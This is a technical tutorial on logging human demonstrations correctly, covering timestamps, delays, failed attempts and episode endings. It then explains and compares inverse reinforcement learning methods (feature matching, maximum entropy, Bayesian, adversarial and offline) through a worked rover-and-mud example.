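| Whether the attempt ended or ran out of time | Every demonstration | Valuing the last state correctly |
| Demonstrator and attempt number | Every demonstration | Checking for practice effects |
| Control rate, device settings and calibration version | Every session | Comparing sessions |

The action sent differs from the action executed when something gets in the way. If the driver pushes north against a fence, the rover stays where it is, and an analyst who has only the executed action will think the driver chose to wait. The difference can also reveal something about the world. In one test in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a robot without force sensors sorts objects that look identical but weigh 50 or 350 grams, so it has to judge each object's weight from the gap between the commanded and actual movement as it lifts.

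Raw readings are worth keeping because software often simplifies them. In *ZETA*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play Grand Theft Auto V from about 4,000 hours of people playing with gamepads. They convert each stick axis to a whole number from −9 to +9 and set anything from −2 to +2 to zero. By their rounding formula, a push of up to 27% of the stick's range counts as no push. This probably does little harm to a game-playing agent, but it could erase the gentle steering a driver uses to keep a little further from a pedestrian. If the file keeps the raw reading, the analyst can choose a different threshold later.

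A seed alone does not always reproduce a simulation's random starting conditions. According to ManiSkill's documentation, when many copies of a simulation run in parallel on a graphics processor, those conditions also depend on the number of copies. Loading the first saved state avoids the problem.

For a real robot, the file should also include the calibration, because the same joint reading can correspond to a different pose after someone recalibrates the arm. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which reports on more than 200,000 hours of data collection, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team found that a miscalibrated robot failed all 30 of its trials. When the training data mixed calibrations, policies succeeded in 66.7% of trials if some of the data matched the calibration of the robot in use, and in 26.7% if none did. These policies were trained to copy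 the demonstrations. In IRL, a calibration error would shift every feature computed from the arm's position, such as its distance from an obstacle.

### Matching actions to states

At 60 frames a second, each frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so a timing error of 100 milliseconds pairs every action with a frame six frames away from the correct one. A rover travelling at one metre a second moves 10 centimetres in that time, so a swerve that began 30 centimetres before a patch of mud will appear to begin 20 or 40 centimetres before it, depending on the direction of the error. In a log with ten steps a second, the same error shifts every action by one step.

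Misaligning actions and states by one step is enough to reverse the result on the grid. Suppose the driver goes round the mud at the last moment, moving east, north, east, east, south and east. This route also takes 6 steps and stays dry. If the log attaches each action to the state one step too early, it will show "east" in the cell just west of the mud and "south" in the cell just north of it, which are both moves into mud that the rover never touched.

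The second move is more misleading, because going through the mud from the cell north of it takes three steps, the same as going round. If we compare going through with going round at these two cells, using the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the correct log is about 12 times as probable if *m* = 3 as if *m* = 0. The shifted log is about 35 times as probable if *m* = 0 as if *m* = 3.

In practice, timing errors can be much larger than 100 milliseconds. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent from ByteDance that learned to play Genshin Impact from 2,424 hours of play by 70 people. A single key started both the video recorder and the input logger, but one took longer to start than the other, so the recordings began 0.8 to 2 seconds apart, or 48 to 120 frames. ByteDance's researchers corrected this by reading the exact time of the first video frame from the video software's log and trimming whichever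 recording had started earlier.

They also had to separate the players' movements from the game's. Genshin Impact periodically moves the mouse cursor back to the centre of the screen, and a log of cursor positions records this as player movement. A log of relative movements omits these resets, but is less accurate in menus, where Windows may speed up the cursor. They recorded both, checking the relative movement every 5 milliseconds, and used whichever suited the scene.

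In *GameWAM*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on recordings of the games Minecraft and ViZDoom. They paired each action with the state observed immediately before it, a convention that suits IRL well. They also marked missing values as missing instead of storing zeros. A zero for "distance to the nearest obstacle", for example, would look like a collision.

Lu and colleagues deliberately match the frame at time *t* with the player's input from *t* + 200 to *t* + 400 milliseconds, because their agent needs time to compute. When the agent plays, its previous command stays active while it computes the next one. This pairing suits an agent that will always act late, but for IRL it introduces the same shift that put the rover in the mud, so an analyst who reuses such data should restore the original times first.

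People take roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, so a fast driver's action responds to a slightly earlier frame than the one showing when they act. The dynamics model must use the state in which the action took effect, but the model of the person's choice may fit better with the state they reacted to. If both streams have timestamps, the analyst can try each pairing and see whether the inferred reward changes. On the grid, the two states are the same because the rover waits for each push of the stick.

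The sampling rate also needs some thought. *GameHorizon Suite* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recorded 5,000 hours of play by 100 people in 21 games, with video at 60 frames a second but mouse input at 20 readings a second, so three frames share each reading. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 6,044 recordings from several sources by converting them all to steps of 200 milliseconds. A rate this coarse can hide brief corrections, while a very fine rate can record a single decision many times. For example, holding the stick north for half a second produces 30 rows at 60 readings a second, and if an algorithm treats those rows as 30 independent choices, its estimates will be far too confident.

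Some public gameplay datasets contain no recorded inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that the makers of these datasets inferred the actions from the video with a model, or read them from a picture of a gamepad on the screen, and that these labels can differ from what the player pressed. IRL would then fit a reward function to labeling errors as well as to the player's choices.

### Delays the person had to work with

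Correcting the timestamps fixes an error in the file, but it does not help if the person saw a delayed image while driving.

*MIRROR* (2026) shows how easy it is to underestimate this delay. Its system makes a humanoid robot copy a person's movements. The software took an average of 54.9 milliseconds to get from the camera image to a command at the robot. But when the researchers filmed the experiments and counted frames, they found that the robot moved about 170 or 250 milliseconds after the person, depending on the control method. Any laboratory can run this inexpensive test by filming the hand and the robot together.

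The Maniformer team recommends keeping the total delay below about 100 milliseconds. It warns that a smoothing filter can delay the movement by more than 200 milliseconds, even if it takes less than a millisecond to compute, because it averages over past readings. An operator who sees an overshoot late will stop, wait and correct it, and the demonstration will include the pause and correction but still count as a success.

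Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, study IRL on such data. With a delay of Δ steps, the file pairs the action at time *t* with the state from time *t* − Δ. They replace that old state with a longer description,

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1})$$

which adds the actions taken since then. Anyone who knows the dynamics can use these actions to work out where the robot probably is now. Zhan and colleagues prove that a reward function based on *x* differs from one based on the old state by at most

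$$\Delta \, L_R \, L_T$$

where *L_R* limits how fast the reward can change as the state changes, and *L_T* limits how far the state can move in one step. A delay therefore matters little for a slow robot with a smooth reward. For the rover the guarantee is weak, because the penalty for mud starts abruptly at the edge of a cell, which makes *L_R* large.

A method that models the delay outperformed standard methods on simulated robots. Its theory assumes that the delay is constant, and it aims to match the demonstrator's performance, which is possible even if the inferred reward is wrong. For a small study, it is simpler to reduce the delay before recording than to model it afterwards.

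### Pauses and failures

People who collect data for behaviour cloning often delete pauses, since a policy that copies them may stop and never start again. ByteDance's researchers removed 95% of the idle actions from the Lumine recordings, along with clips dominated by camera jitter, which left 1,731 of the 2,424 hours. Guo and colleagues removed redundant empty actions together with their frames, so the remaining frames and actions stayed aligned.

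A pause can be evidence for IRL, because a driver who stops to let another vehicle pass is showing a preference. Cutting that pause makes the other vehicle jump across the road between two rows of the log. Keeping every pause is also risky. If the analyst is inferring the penalty for each step as well as *m*, a driver who stops to answer the phone will seem not to mind wasting time, and their dislike of mud will look larger by comparison. It is best to keep the pauses, label them, and ask the driver about the long ones while they still remember.

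Detours caused by the equipment are harder to spot. In the Maniformer experiment, policies trained on demonstrations with unnecessary detours kept about 90% of the extra distance, but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. When 80% of the demonstrations had detours, the robot took 29% longer. The experiment did not involve IRL, but an IRL method would have to explain the same extra distance, and might do so by inferring a preference the demonstrator did not have.

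Deleting failed attempts does more damage. RLinf's recorder has an option to save only successful attempts, and its script for real robots always does this, stopping after a set number of successes, 20 by default. Suppose a driver takes the dry route on 10 of 20 drives and the muddy route on the other 10, and the rover gets stuck on half of the muddy drives. If the software deletes the failed drives, the file will contain ten dry drives and five muddy ones. The estimated log-odds of the dry route rise from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, that adds 0.69 to the estimate of *m*, although the driver dislikes mud no more than before.

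Some failures are slips of the thumb that provide little evidence of what the person wants. Labeling each trajectory as a success or failure, instead of deleting the failures, lets the analyst run the inference with and without them and preserves a record of how many there were.

Labels also need checking after loading. The sample code in ManiSkill's documentation overwrites the success labels with a different field when it moves data to a chosen processor.

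### How an episode ends

An attempt can end because the task is over or because time ran out. The loop above records these separately as `terminated` and `truncated`, as does ManiSkill's file format. In the `imitation` library, the `terminal` field should be false for an attempt that ran out of time.

Mistaking a time limit for the end of the task changes the estimate of *m*. Suppose a time limit stops every drive after 5 steps, when a driver on the dry route is in the cell north of the goal with one step left. If the analyst treats the drive as complete, the dry route appears to cost 5 instead of 6, and its advantage becomes *m* − 1 instead of *m* − 2. For a driver with β = 1 who takes the dry route 73% of the time, the analyst will then estimate *m* = 2, when the true value is 3.

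Genuine endings can cause trouble too, by revealing the goal to the algorithm. Suppose the episode ends when the rover reaches the goal, and an algorithm has learned only that every step is worth −1. A planner with this reward will drive straight to the goal, because the penalties stop there. The information about the goal came from the rule for ending the episode, although the result looks as if the algorithm had learned where the person wanted to go.

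The documentation of the imitation library warns about tasks whose episodes vary in length. In two standard test tasks of this kind, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, an algorithm can succeed by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. Some algorithms are biased towards positive or negative rewards and do well when the task happens to suit that bias. The documentation cites a 2021 result by Kostrikov and colleagues, in which GAIL, a well-known imitation method, reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. By default, the library blocks training with GAIL and a related IRL method, AIRL, on tasks of varying length.

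Giving every episode the same length fixes this. The rover could stay at the goal, without penalty, until step 20. A reward of −1 on every step then totals −20 whatever the rover does, so the algorithm has to learn from the demonstrations that being at the goal is different. People needn't sit through the extra steps, because the analyst can add them afterwards if the file records which drives reached the goal and which ran out of time.

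### Information the person had and the file lacks

A driver who crosses mud only when they can see it is dry will look inconsistent if the log doesn't record whether the mud was wet. If it is wet on seven days out of ten, fitting the Boltzmann model will yield a moderate dislike of mud and a good deal of error in the driver's choices.

The Maniformer team had the equivalent problem with a robot that had to choose which arm to use. When the recorded images did not show what the operator's choice was based on, the trained policy picked the right arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the operators included the search for the object in the demonstration, so that the robot's cameras recorded it too, the policy picked the right arm 100% of the time.

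Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to estimate how much relevant information a dataset is missing. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL will infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors know what they are doing, and look for the smallest addition to the data that would make the doctors' decisions look right.

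They write the reward for trajectory *n* as

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

where *x* is the recorded observation and *r̄* is a reward that all the trajectories share. The sum adds a private adjustment for each trajectory. Each term raises or lowers the reward of action *a* near a point μ_*k*, and the function κ makes the effect fade with distance from that point. The method first fits the shared reward alone, as ordinary IRL would. It then freezes that reward and fits the adjustments *z*, with a penalty that keeps them few and small. The average size of *z* is the measure of how much information may be missing.

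Benac and colleagues tested this on navigation tasks in which a hidden variable decided whether the demonstrator went left or right. Ordinary IRL predicted 67.9% of actions correctly around the fork, and the adjusted version predicted 99.6%. The size of *z* was 1.2 with one hidden variable and one fork, 1.1 when one variable controlled two forks, and 2.7 when two separate variables controlled them. The size of *z* therefore tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of forks. In a cancer-treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition.

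Another test used records of how intensive-care staff treated low blood pressure. The size was 5.63 with 14 clinical measurements and the time, and 13.66 with the time alone. Adding a few measurements that predict little to the time-only version lowered it only to 13.56. Even with all the measurements, ordinary IRL predicted 63% of the treatments, compared with 89% for the adjusted version.

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that anything is missing, because every trajectory gets its own adjustments and these can also absorb ordinary mistakes. The method can't distinguish a doctor who saw something unrecorded from one who made an error, so it has to assume which happened. The changes in size are more informative, since they show which measurements account for the decisions. The simulated tests used 500 trajectories each, far more than someone can record with a gamepad in an afternoon.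 With a few dozen drives, it is easier to ask the driver what they were looking at and add a column for it.

### Replaying the recording

The most useful test is to load the first saved state, replay the recorded actions, and compare the new states with the recorded ones. On the rover's grid they should match exactly. With the shifted log, the first action is north instead of east, so the rover goes wrong on the first step of the replay and later drives through the mud.

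Exact matches are rare in more complicated settings. ByteDance's researchers replayed segments of the Lumine data in the game and compared them with the original video. Most segments of a few seconds matched, but randomness in the game made the replay drift after more than ten seconds or when the camera turned a long way. According to ManiSkill's documentation, its saved states may not be enough to reproduce a trajectory. Replaying short segments, each from a saved state, avoids most of these problems. If a segment still doesn't match, the analyst can shift its actions a few steps earlier or later and replay it. A much better match at another offset points to a timing error.

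A replay can't reveal failures that were deleted or information that only the demonstrator had. It may also not reveal that a video is out of sync with a correct log of states and actions, so it helps to record a visible event, such as a light that comes on with a button press, at the start and end of each session.

A laboratory can run these checks on the first three demonstrations, before collecting any more:

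- Every file has exactly one more observation than it has actions, and the last observation comes from before the reset.
- Short replays from saved states match the recording, and no other offset matches better.
- The light and the button press agree to within half a control step, at the end of the session as well as the start.
- Film of the hand and the robot shows a total delay below about 100 milliseconds.
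- The number of files equals the number of attempts, including failures.
- Attempts that ran out of time carry a different flag from attempts that reached the goal.
- The demonstrator has watched one replay using only what the file contains, and could explain each choice from it.

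## Recovering a reward function from the recordings

Most IRL algorithms start with a candidate reward function, work out how someone pursuing it would behave, compare that behaviour with the recordings, adjust the candidate, and repeat. The four methods below make the comparison in different ways, so they need different information and give different kinds of answer.

The example throughout is four rover drives by one person, three by the dry route and one through the mud. As before, each step reduces the reward by 1, entering the mud reduces it by a further *m*, and β is 1.

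### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng compare totals. For a policy π, they define the *feature expectations*

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

where φ(*s*) lists the features of state *s*. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights *w*, the expected return is *w* · μ(π). The gap in return between two policies is therefore limited by the gap in their totals:

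$$|\,w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E\,| \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2$$

Here μ_*E* is the demonstrator's totals and *w*\* is the true weights, scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1.

The method takes the features, the trajectories, and either the dynamics or a simulator to plan in. The simpler of its two versions works like this:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations to estimate μ_*E*.
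2. Pick any policy and compute its totals, μ̄.
3. Set the weights to *w* = μ_*E* − μ̄, which rewards whatever the demonstrator did more of.
4. Find the best policy for those weights and compute its totals, μ.
5. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_*E* on the line through μ̄ and μ.
6. Repeat from step 3 until μ̄ is within a chosen distance ε of μ_*E*.

The algorithm outputs a list of policies and a probability for each, which the robot uses to pick one at random before each attempt. A person can instead look through the list and choose one, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving experiment after 30 rounds. Each round requires solving a complete planning problem, and their upper bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features.

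The rover's totals (steps, mud) are (4, 1) on the short route and (6, 0) on the dry one, and the four drives average (5.5, 0.25). Starting from the short route, step 3 of the algorithm gives weights of +1.5 per step and −0.75 for mud. If the planner can choose only between the two routes, it picks the dry one, which scores 9 against 5.25. The demonstrator's average lies on the line between the two routes' totals, so the algorithm stops and returns a policy that takes the dry route three times in four.

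That matches the driver's behaviour perfectly, but the weights are badly wrong. They give a positive reward for every step, although the driver's actual reward for each step is −1, so a robot that planned freely with them would drive around on dry ground forever.

The match can also be inexact in practice. The driver who was trying to hit other cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and 47% in the right lane, while the policy Abbeel and Ng selected spent 32% in the middle lane and 58% in the right.

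### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible, so that it expresses no preference the totals don't require. When the dynamics involve no chance, this turns out to be the Boltzmann model applied to whole trajectories:

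$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here *f*_ζ is the feature counts along trajectory ζ, θ is the weights (with β absorbed into them), and *Z* is the sum of the numerator over every possible trajectory. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes the recordings most probable. The slope of the average log-likelihood *L* is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones:

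$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

If the model crosses mud more often than the demonstrator did, the next update lowers the reward for crossing mud. The search stops when the model's counts match the demonstrator's.

The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm computes the expected counts without listing them:

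1. A backward pass starts from the end states and finds, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing. The share that belongs to each action is that action's probability.
2. A forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to find how often the model visits each state.
3. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected counts, and the weights move in the direction of the slope.

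The algorithm takes the dynamics, a complete list of states, the features and the trajectories, and returns one weight per feature, with no measure of uncertainty. The two passes over all the states, which it repeats at every update, take the most computation.

For the rover, the slope with respect to *m* is the model's probability of crossing the mud minus 0.25, the observed share. At *m* = 2 that probability is 0.5, so the slope is positive and *m* rises. *m* stops rising when the dry route is three times as probable as the muddy one, which happens when e^(*m* − 2) = 3. The best estimate is therefore *m* = 2 + ln 3, or about 3.10.

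If the driver takes the dry route all four times, the slope is the model's probability of crossing the mud, which is always above zero. The probability of the recordings therefore keeps rising as *m* increases, from 0.29 at *m* = 3 to 0.82 at *m* = 5 and 0.999 at *m* = 10, so there is no finite best estimate. Software will still print a number, but that number depends on when the search stopped.

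The estimate also depends on which trajectories the model counts. There are four dry routes of 6 steps, because the driver can leave the row at either of the two cells before the mud and rejoin it at either of the two cells after. If the model includes all four and the straight route, the odds of staying dry become 4e^(*m* − 2). The same three dry drives and one muddy drive then give *m* = 2 + ln(3/4), or about 1.71, and a robot using that value would drive through the mud.

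Applying the Boltzmann model to one action at a time can also make equally good paths unequally likely. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which begin with the same road. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. An action-by-action model gives 50% to the path with its own first road and 25% to each of the others, and it gives different probabilities for the return trip.

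They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road map with over 300,000 segments and 22 features, such as road type and number of left turns. They compared the trajectories only with a fixed set of reasonably good paths. After fitting the weights to about 1,850 trips, they predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe this result as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly, but at least 90% of the distance matched on 53.0% of trips.

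The 2008 method is only approximate when transitions involve chance. Rawat and Rust explain that it then favours risky actions, because the entropy it maximises includes the randomness of the world. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's choices, and most later work builds on that version.

### Bayesian IRL and the role of the prior

Ramachandran and Amir keep every reward function under consideration and give each one a probability. They start with a *prior*, which is the probability of each reward function before seeing any demonstrations, and multiply it by the likelihood of the recorded actions:

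$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a,R)}}$$

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*, *R*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, if the reward function is *R*. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each reward function given the data.

Suppose that *m* must be 1, 3 or 5, and that the analyst considers these equally likely. Treating each drive as one choice between two routes gives:

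| | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the dry route | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood of three dry drives and one muddy | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.041 |
| Posterior after three dry drives in four | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Posterior after four dry drives in four | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The last row gives a usable answer where maximum likelihood gave none, with an average *m* of about 4.5. But the upper limit comes entirely from the prior, which ruled out anything above 5. If the analyst adds *m* = 30 as a fourth equally likely value, the average rises to 16.5, because four dry drives fit *m* = 30 slightly better than they fit *m* = 5. In the case with one muddy drive, adding *m* = 30 has almost no effect, because a driver with that value would cross the mud less than once in a trillion drives.

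The prior's weights matter as well as its range. An analyst who thinks most drivers barely mind mud might start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the values 1, 3 and 5. After three dry drives in four, the probabilities become 0.19, 0.71 and 0.09. The most probable value is still 3, but 1 is now more probable than 5.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend matching the prior to the task. A uniform prior treats all rewards up to some maximum as equally likely. A Gaussian or Laplace prior suits tasks in which most states have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior suits tasks with a few valuable goal states and many poor ones. For adventure games, they used a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, and they recovered the rewards more accurately than with a prior that lacked this information. They also suggest a flat prior over all rewards for analysts who don't want to set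 a maximum. This prior would fail for the driver who always stays dry, because the likelihood levels off at 1 as *m* grows, so the total probability is infinite.

Real problems have too many reward functions to list in a table, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Choose a random reward function from a grid of possible values and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, which differs by one small step.
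3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, update it, which usually takes only a few steps because the new policy is similar.
4. Compare the posterior probabilities. Move if the proposal is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Record the current reward function and repeat from step 2.

Over many repetitions, the share of samples at each reward function approaches its posterior probability. The method requires knowing the task's dynamics but no new interaction with the task. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a uniform prior over a suitably narrow range, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Each step also requires some planning.

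A robot still has to act on a single policy, and the best choice on average is provably the one that is optimal for the mean reward function. When three of the four drives are dry, the mean of *m* in the three-value example is about 3.3, so the robot should go round the mud.

Reporting only the most probable reward function takes less computation. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it by gradient ascent on the posterior, and show that most earlier IRL algorithms amount to finding the most probable reward function under some choice of prior and likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, because IRL posteriors tend to have several peaks and the highest may not be representative.

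A penalty on large weights, which many programs apply by default, is also a prior. Subtracting 0.2*m* from the log-likelihood of four dry drives gives a best estimate of 4.9, and subtracting 0.04*m* gives 6.6. Both estimates show that the driver dislikes mud, but they reveal little else about the driver.

Sampling has become more practical since 2007. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler called ValueWalk and reports that, on several control tasks, it imitates the demonstrator better than PolicyWalk and AVRIL, a faster Bayesian method from 2021.

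### Adversarial IRL

The methods so far plan with a model of the task. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the planning with trial and error. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy alongside a *discriminator*, a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's moves from the policy's. The discriminator has a special form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

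The functions *g* and *h* are neural networks, and *s*′ is the next state. The recovered reward is *g*. The function *h* is meant to absorb the benefit of moving to a better position, so that *g* doesn't have to include it. Without *h*, a step towards the goal could look rewarding in itself, which would mislead a robot on a different map.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the task and record its trajectories.
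2. Train the discriminator to separate these from the demonstrations.
3. Compute a reward for each move as log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is high when the move looks like the demonstrator's.
4. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, using that reward.

AIRL doesn't need known dynamics, but it needs new interaction with the environment in every round, and its reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. It returns one reward function and one policy, with no measure of uncertainty. GAIL is similar, but its discriminator lacks the special form that AIRL uses. Once GAIL's policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and contains no information about the reward.

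Fu and colleagues prove that *g* equals the true reward plus a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, the states meet a condition on how they connect, and training reaches its optimum. The rover could satisfy all of this if every drive has the same length and the rover waits at the goal without penalty. In that ideal case, *g* would be 1 lower on a dry cell than at the goal, and a further *m* lower on mud.

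The benefit appears when the task changes. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged robot that loses the use of two legs after training. The GAIL policy failed completely, while a robot retrained with AIRL's reward learned to crawl. The demonstrations came from trained policies, not people, so the test provides little evidence about human error. Rawat and Rust add that in most economic applications the reward depends on the action, which makes the separation between *g* and *h* only approximate.

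### Learning rewards from pixels

A person chose the rover's two features in advance. A recording of a video game contains only pixels, so the algorithm has to discover the features as well as their weights. Tucker, Gleave and Russell tried this in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018), using a version of AIRL on two games, Catcher and the Atari racing game Enduro. In Catcher, a paddle gains a point for each falling block it touches and loses one for each block that lands. The demonstrations were eight trajectories from a policy trained on the real score. The IRL algorithm had no access to that score.

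They give several reasons why pixels made the problem hard. An Atari state had 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a difficult simulated humanoid robot. Rewards in games are also abrupt, because a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. A good player may dodge an obstacle to the left or right, so a reward that treats both directions as fairly good can produce a policy that doesn't go far enough either way and crashes.

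The discriminator also tended to memorise the eight trajectories instead of learning what they had in common. Tucker and colleagues therefore trained it on many rounds of the policy's play instead of only the latest 1,024 steps, and kept the average and spread of the reward constant between rounds. They also compressed each frame into a short code, using a network trained on frames from random play. Standard compression networks sometimes erased the ball in Pong, so the team designed one that sorts pixels into types of object.

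On Catcher, the best versions scored about as well as the demonstrator. Most of the improvement came from the larger training sets, and compression made no difference to the score. On Enduro, the basic version scored zero, the same as random play. The improved versions scored some points, but far fewer than the demonstrator's 400 or more. Their policies had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, which is a serious omission when using IRL to learn what a driver cares about.

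Compression reduced memorisation on Enduro. A discriminator trained on 1,024 compressed frames wrongly rejected fewer unseen demonstrations than one trained on about 16 times as many raw frames.

More recent work has recovered rewards from other kinds of unstructured data. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues applied AIRL to people reading serialised fiction. The state included the text of each chapter, and the reader could continue or stop. Lee and colleagues fixed the reward for stopping at zero to give the other rewards a reference point. They then used the estimated rewards to compare pricing policies, and concluded that charging for the most engaging chapters and leaving weaker ones free would bring in more money.

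With a few dozen recordings, it is often easier to learn from a handful of named features, such as the distance to the nearest car, than from raw pixels. A vision model can measure these features in each frame, and the analyst can then use one of the simpler methods. Measurement errors will affect the inferred weights, so it is worth checking a sample of frames by hand.

### Working from a fixed dataset

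*Offline IRL* uses only existing data. Sun and van der Schaar define it as IRL with unknown dynamics and no possibility of further interaction. Hospital records usually fit this definition, since nobody can go back and try a different treatment on a past patient.

One common approach has two stages. The first uses the Boltzmann model in reverse, turning the frequency of each action into a difference in value:

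$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

The second separates the immediate reward from everything that follows:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,E[V(s')]$$

*V*(*s*′) is the value of the next state. The recordings show which states followed each action, so the algorithm can estimate this term without knowing the dynamics. The rover took the dry route in three drives out of four, so that route is better by ln 3, or 1.10. Its 2 extra steps reduce its reward by 2, so avoiding the mud must be worth 3.10, the same estimate as before. Because the first stage gives only differences, the analyst must supply the reward for one action in each state.

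Economists have used estimators of this kind since 1993. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains how the economic and machine-learning methods fit the same model and lists the limitations of each classical estimator. Some become too slow when there are many states, and some need an estimate of the transition probabilities first. Others can become unstable during training, or biased because they force the values into too simple a form.

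Methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to remove these limits. Rawat and Rust describe GLADIUS, which trains one neural network to estimate *Q* and another to estimate the expected value of the next state, then subtracts to get the reward. Its developers proved that the error shrinks towards zero with more training and data, provided the networks can represent the true values.

*BiCQL-ML* (2025) infers the reward without training a separate policy. An algorithm can easily overestimate the values of actions that rarely appear in the data, so the method uses conservative Q-learning, which deliberately keeps those values low. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the loop between reward and policy and reports much shorter training times. Its tests include a maze and a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. The method outputs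 a reward function, which the researchers test by training a new policy on it and measuring how well the policy does in the original task.

Other offline methods use different evidence. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from people's rankings of trajectories, labels every step in a fixed dataset with that reward, and trains a policy on the labelled data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal, and tests this on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model.

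The main weakness of offline IRL is missing data. If a driver always takes the dry route, the recordings never show the rover entering the mud, so an offline method cannot determine whether the rover would get through or sink. A method given the dynamics can at least calculate that the goal is two cells further on. Rawat and Rust warn that sparse data lead to noisy and unreliable rewards, and that predicting behaviour under changed dynamics still requires a model of those dynamics.

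One remedy is to record extra transitions that are not demonstrations. The loop-free method uses a second dataset, collected from a reference policy, alongside the expert demonstrations. A laboratory could steer the rover at random for ten minutes, including through mud, and use the recording to learn how the rover moves. It should keep this recording separate from the demonstrations because random steering is not evidence of what anyone wants.

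### Choosing a method when demonstrations are few

| Method | Needs known dynamics? | Needs new interaction? | Reports uncertainty? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Yes, or a simulator | Only if the dynamics are unknown | No | One planning problem per round |
| Maximum entropy | Yes, with a list of states | No | No | Two passes over all states per update |
| Bayesian | Yes | No | Yes | Planning for thousands of reward functions |
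| Adversarial | No | Yes, in every round | No | Repeated reinforcement learning |
| Offline | No | No | Not usually | Data that cover the alternatives |

With a few dozen demonstrations, a simulator and a short list of features, Bayesian IRL is usually the best place to start, because it is the only one of the four main methods that shows how uncertain the reward remains given the recordings. With two unknown weights, an analyst can try 50 values of each, solve the planning problem for all 2,500 combinations, and fill in a larger version of the rover table. This is quick on a small grid. Four weights would require 6.25 million combinations, so beyond two or three weights the analyst needs a sampler such as PolicyWalk.

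It helps to choose the prior before looking at the data and then repeat the analysis with a wider one. If the answer changes substantially, as it did when *m* = 30 was added to the list, the demonstrations have not determined it. Using fewer features also helps, because each one adds a weight that the same few recordings have to determine.

Maximum-entropy IRL is a good choice when there are many features or too many states for repeated sampling, as on a road map. In a small dataset, the demonstrator will often have avoided some feature every time, so the analyst should penalize large weights and report how the estimates change with the penalty.

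Feature matching is enough if the robot only needs to do the same task in the same place. The weights it recovers should not be used in a planner for a new task or to describe what the demonstrator wants.

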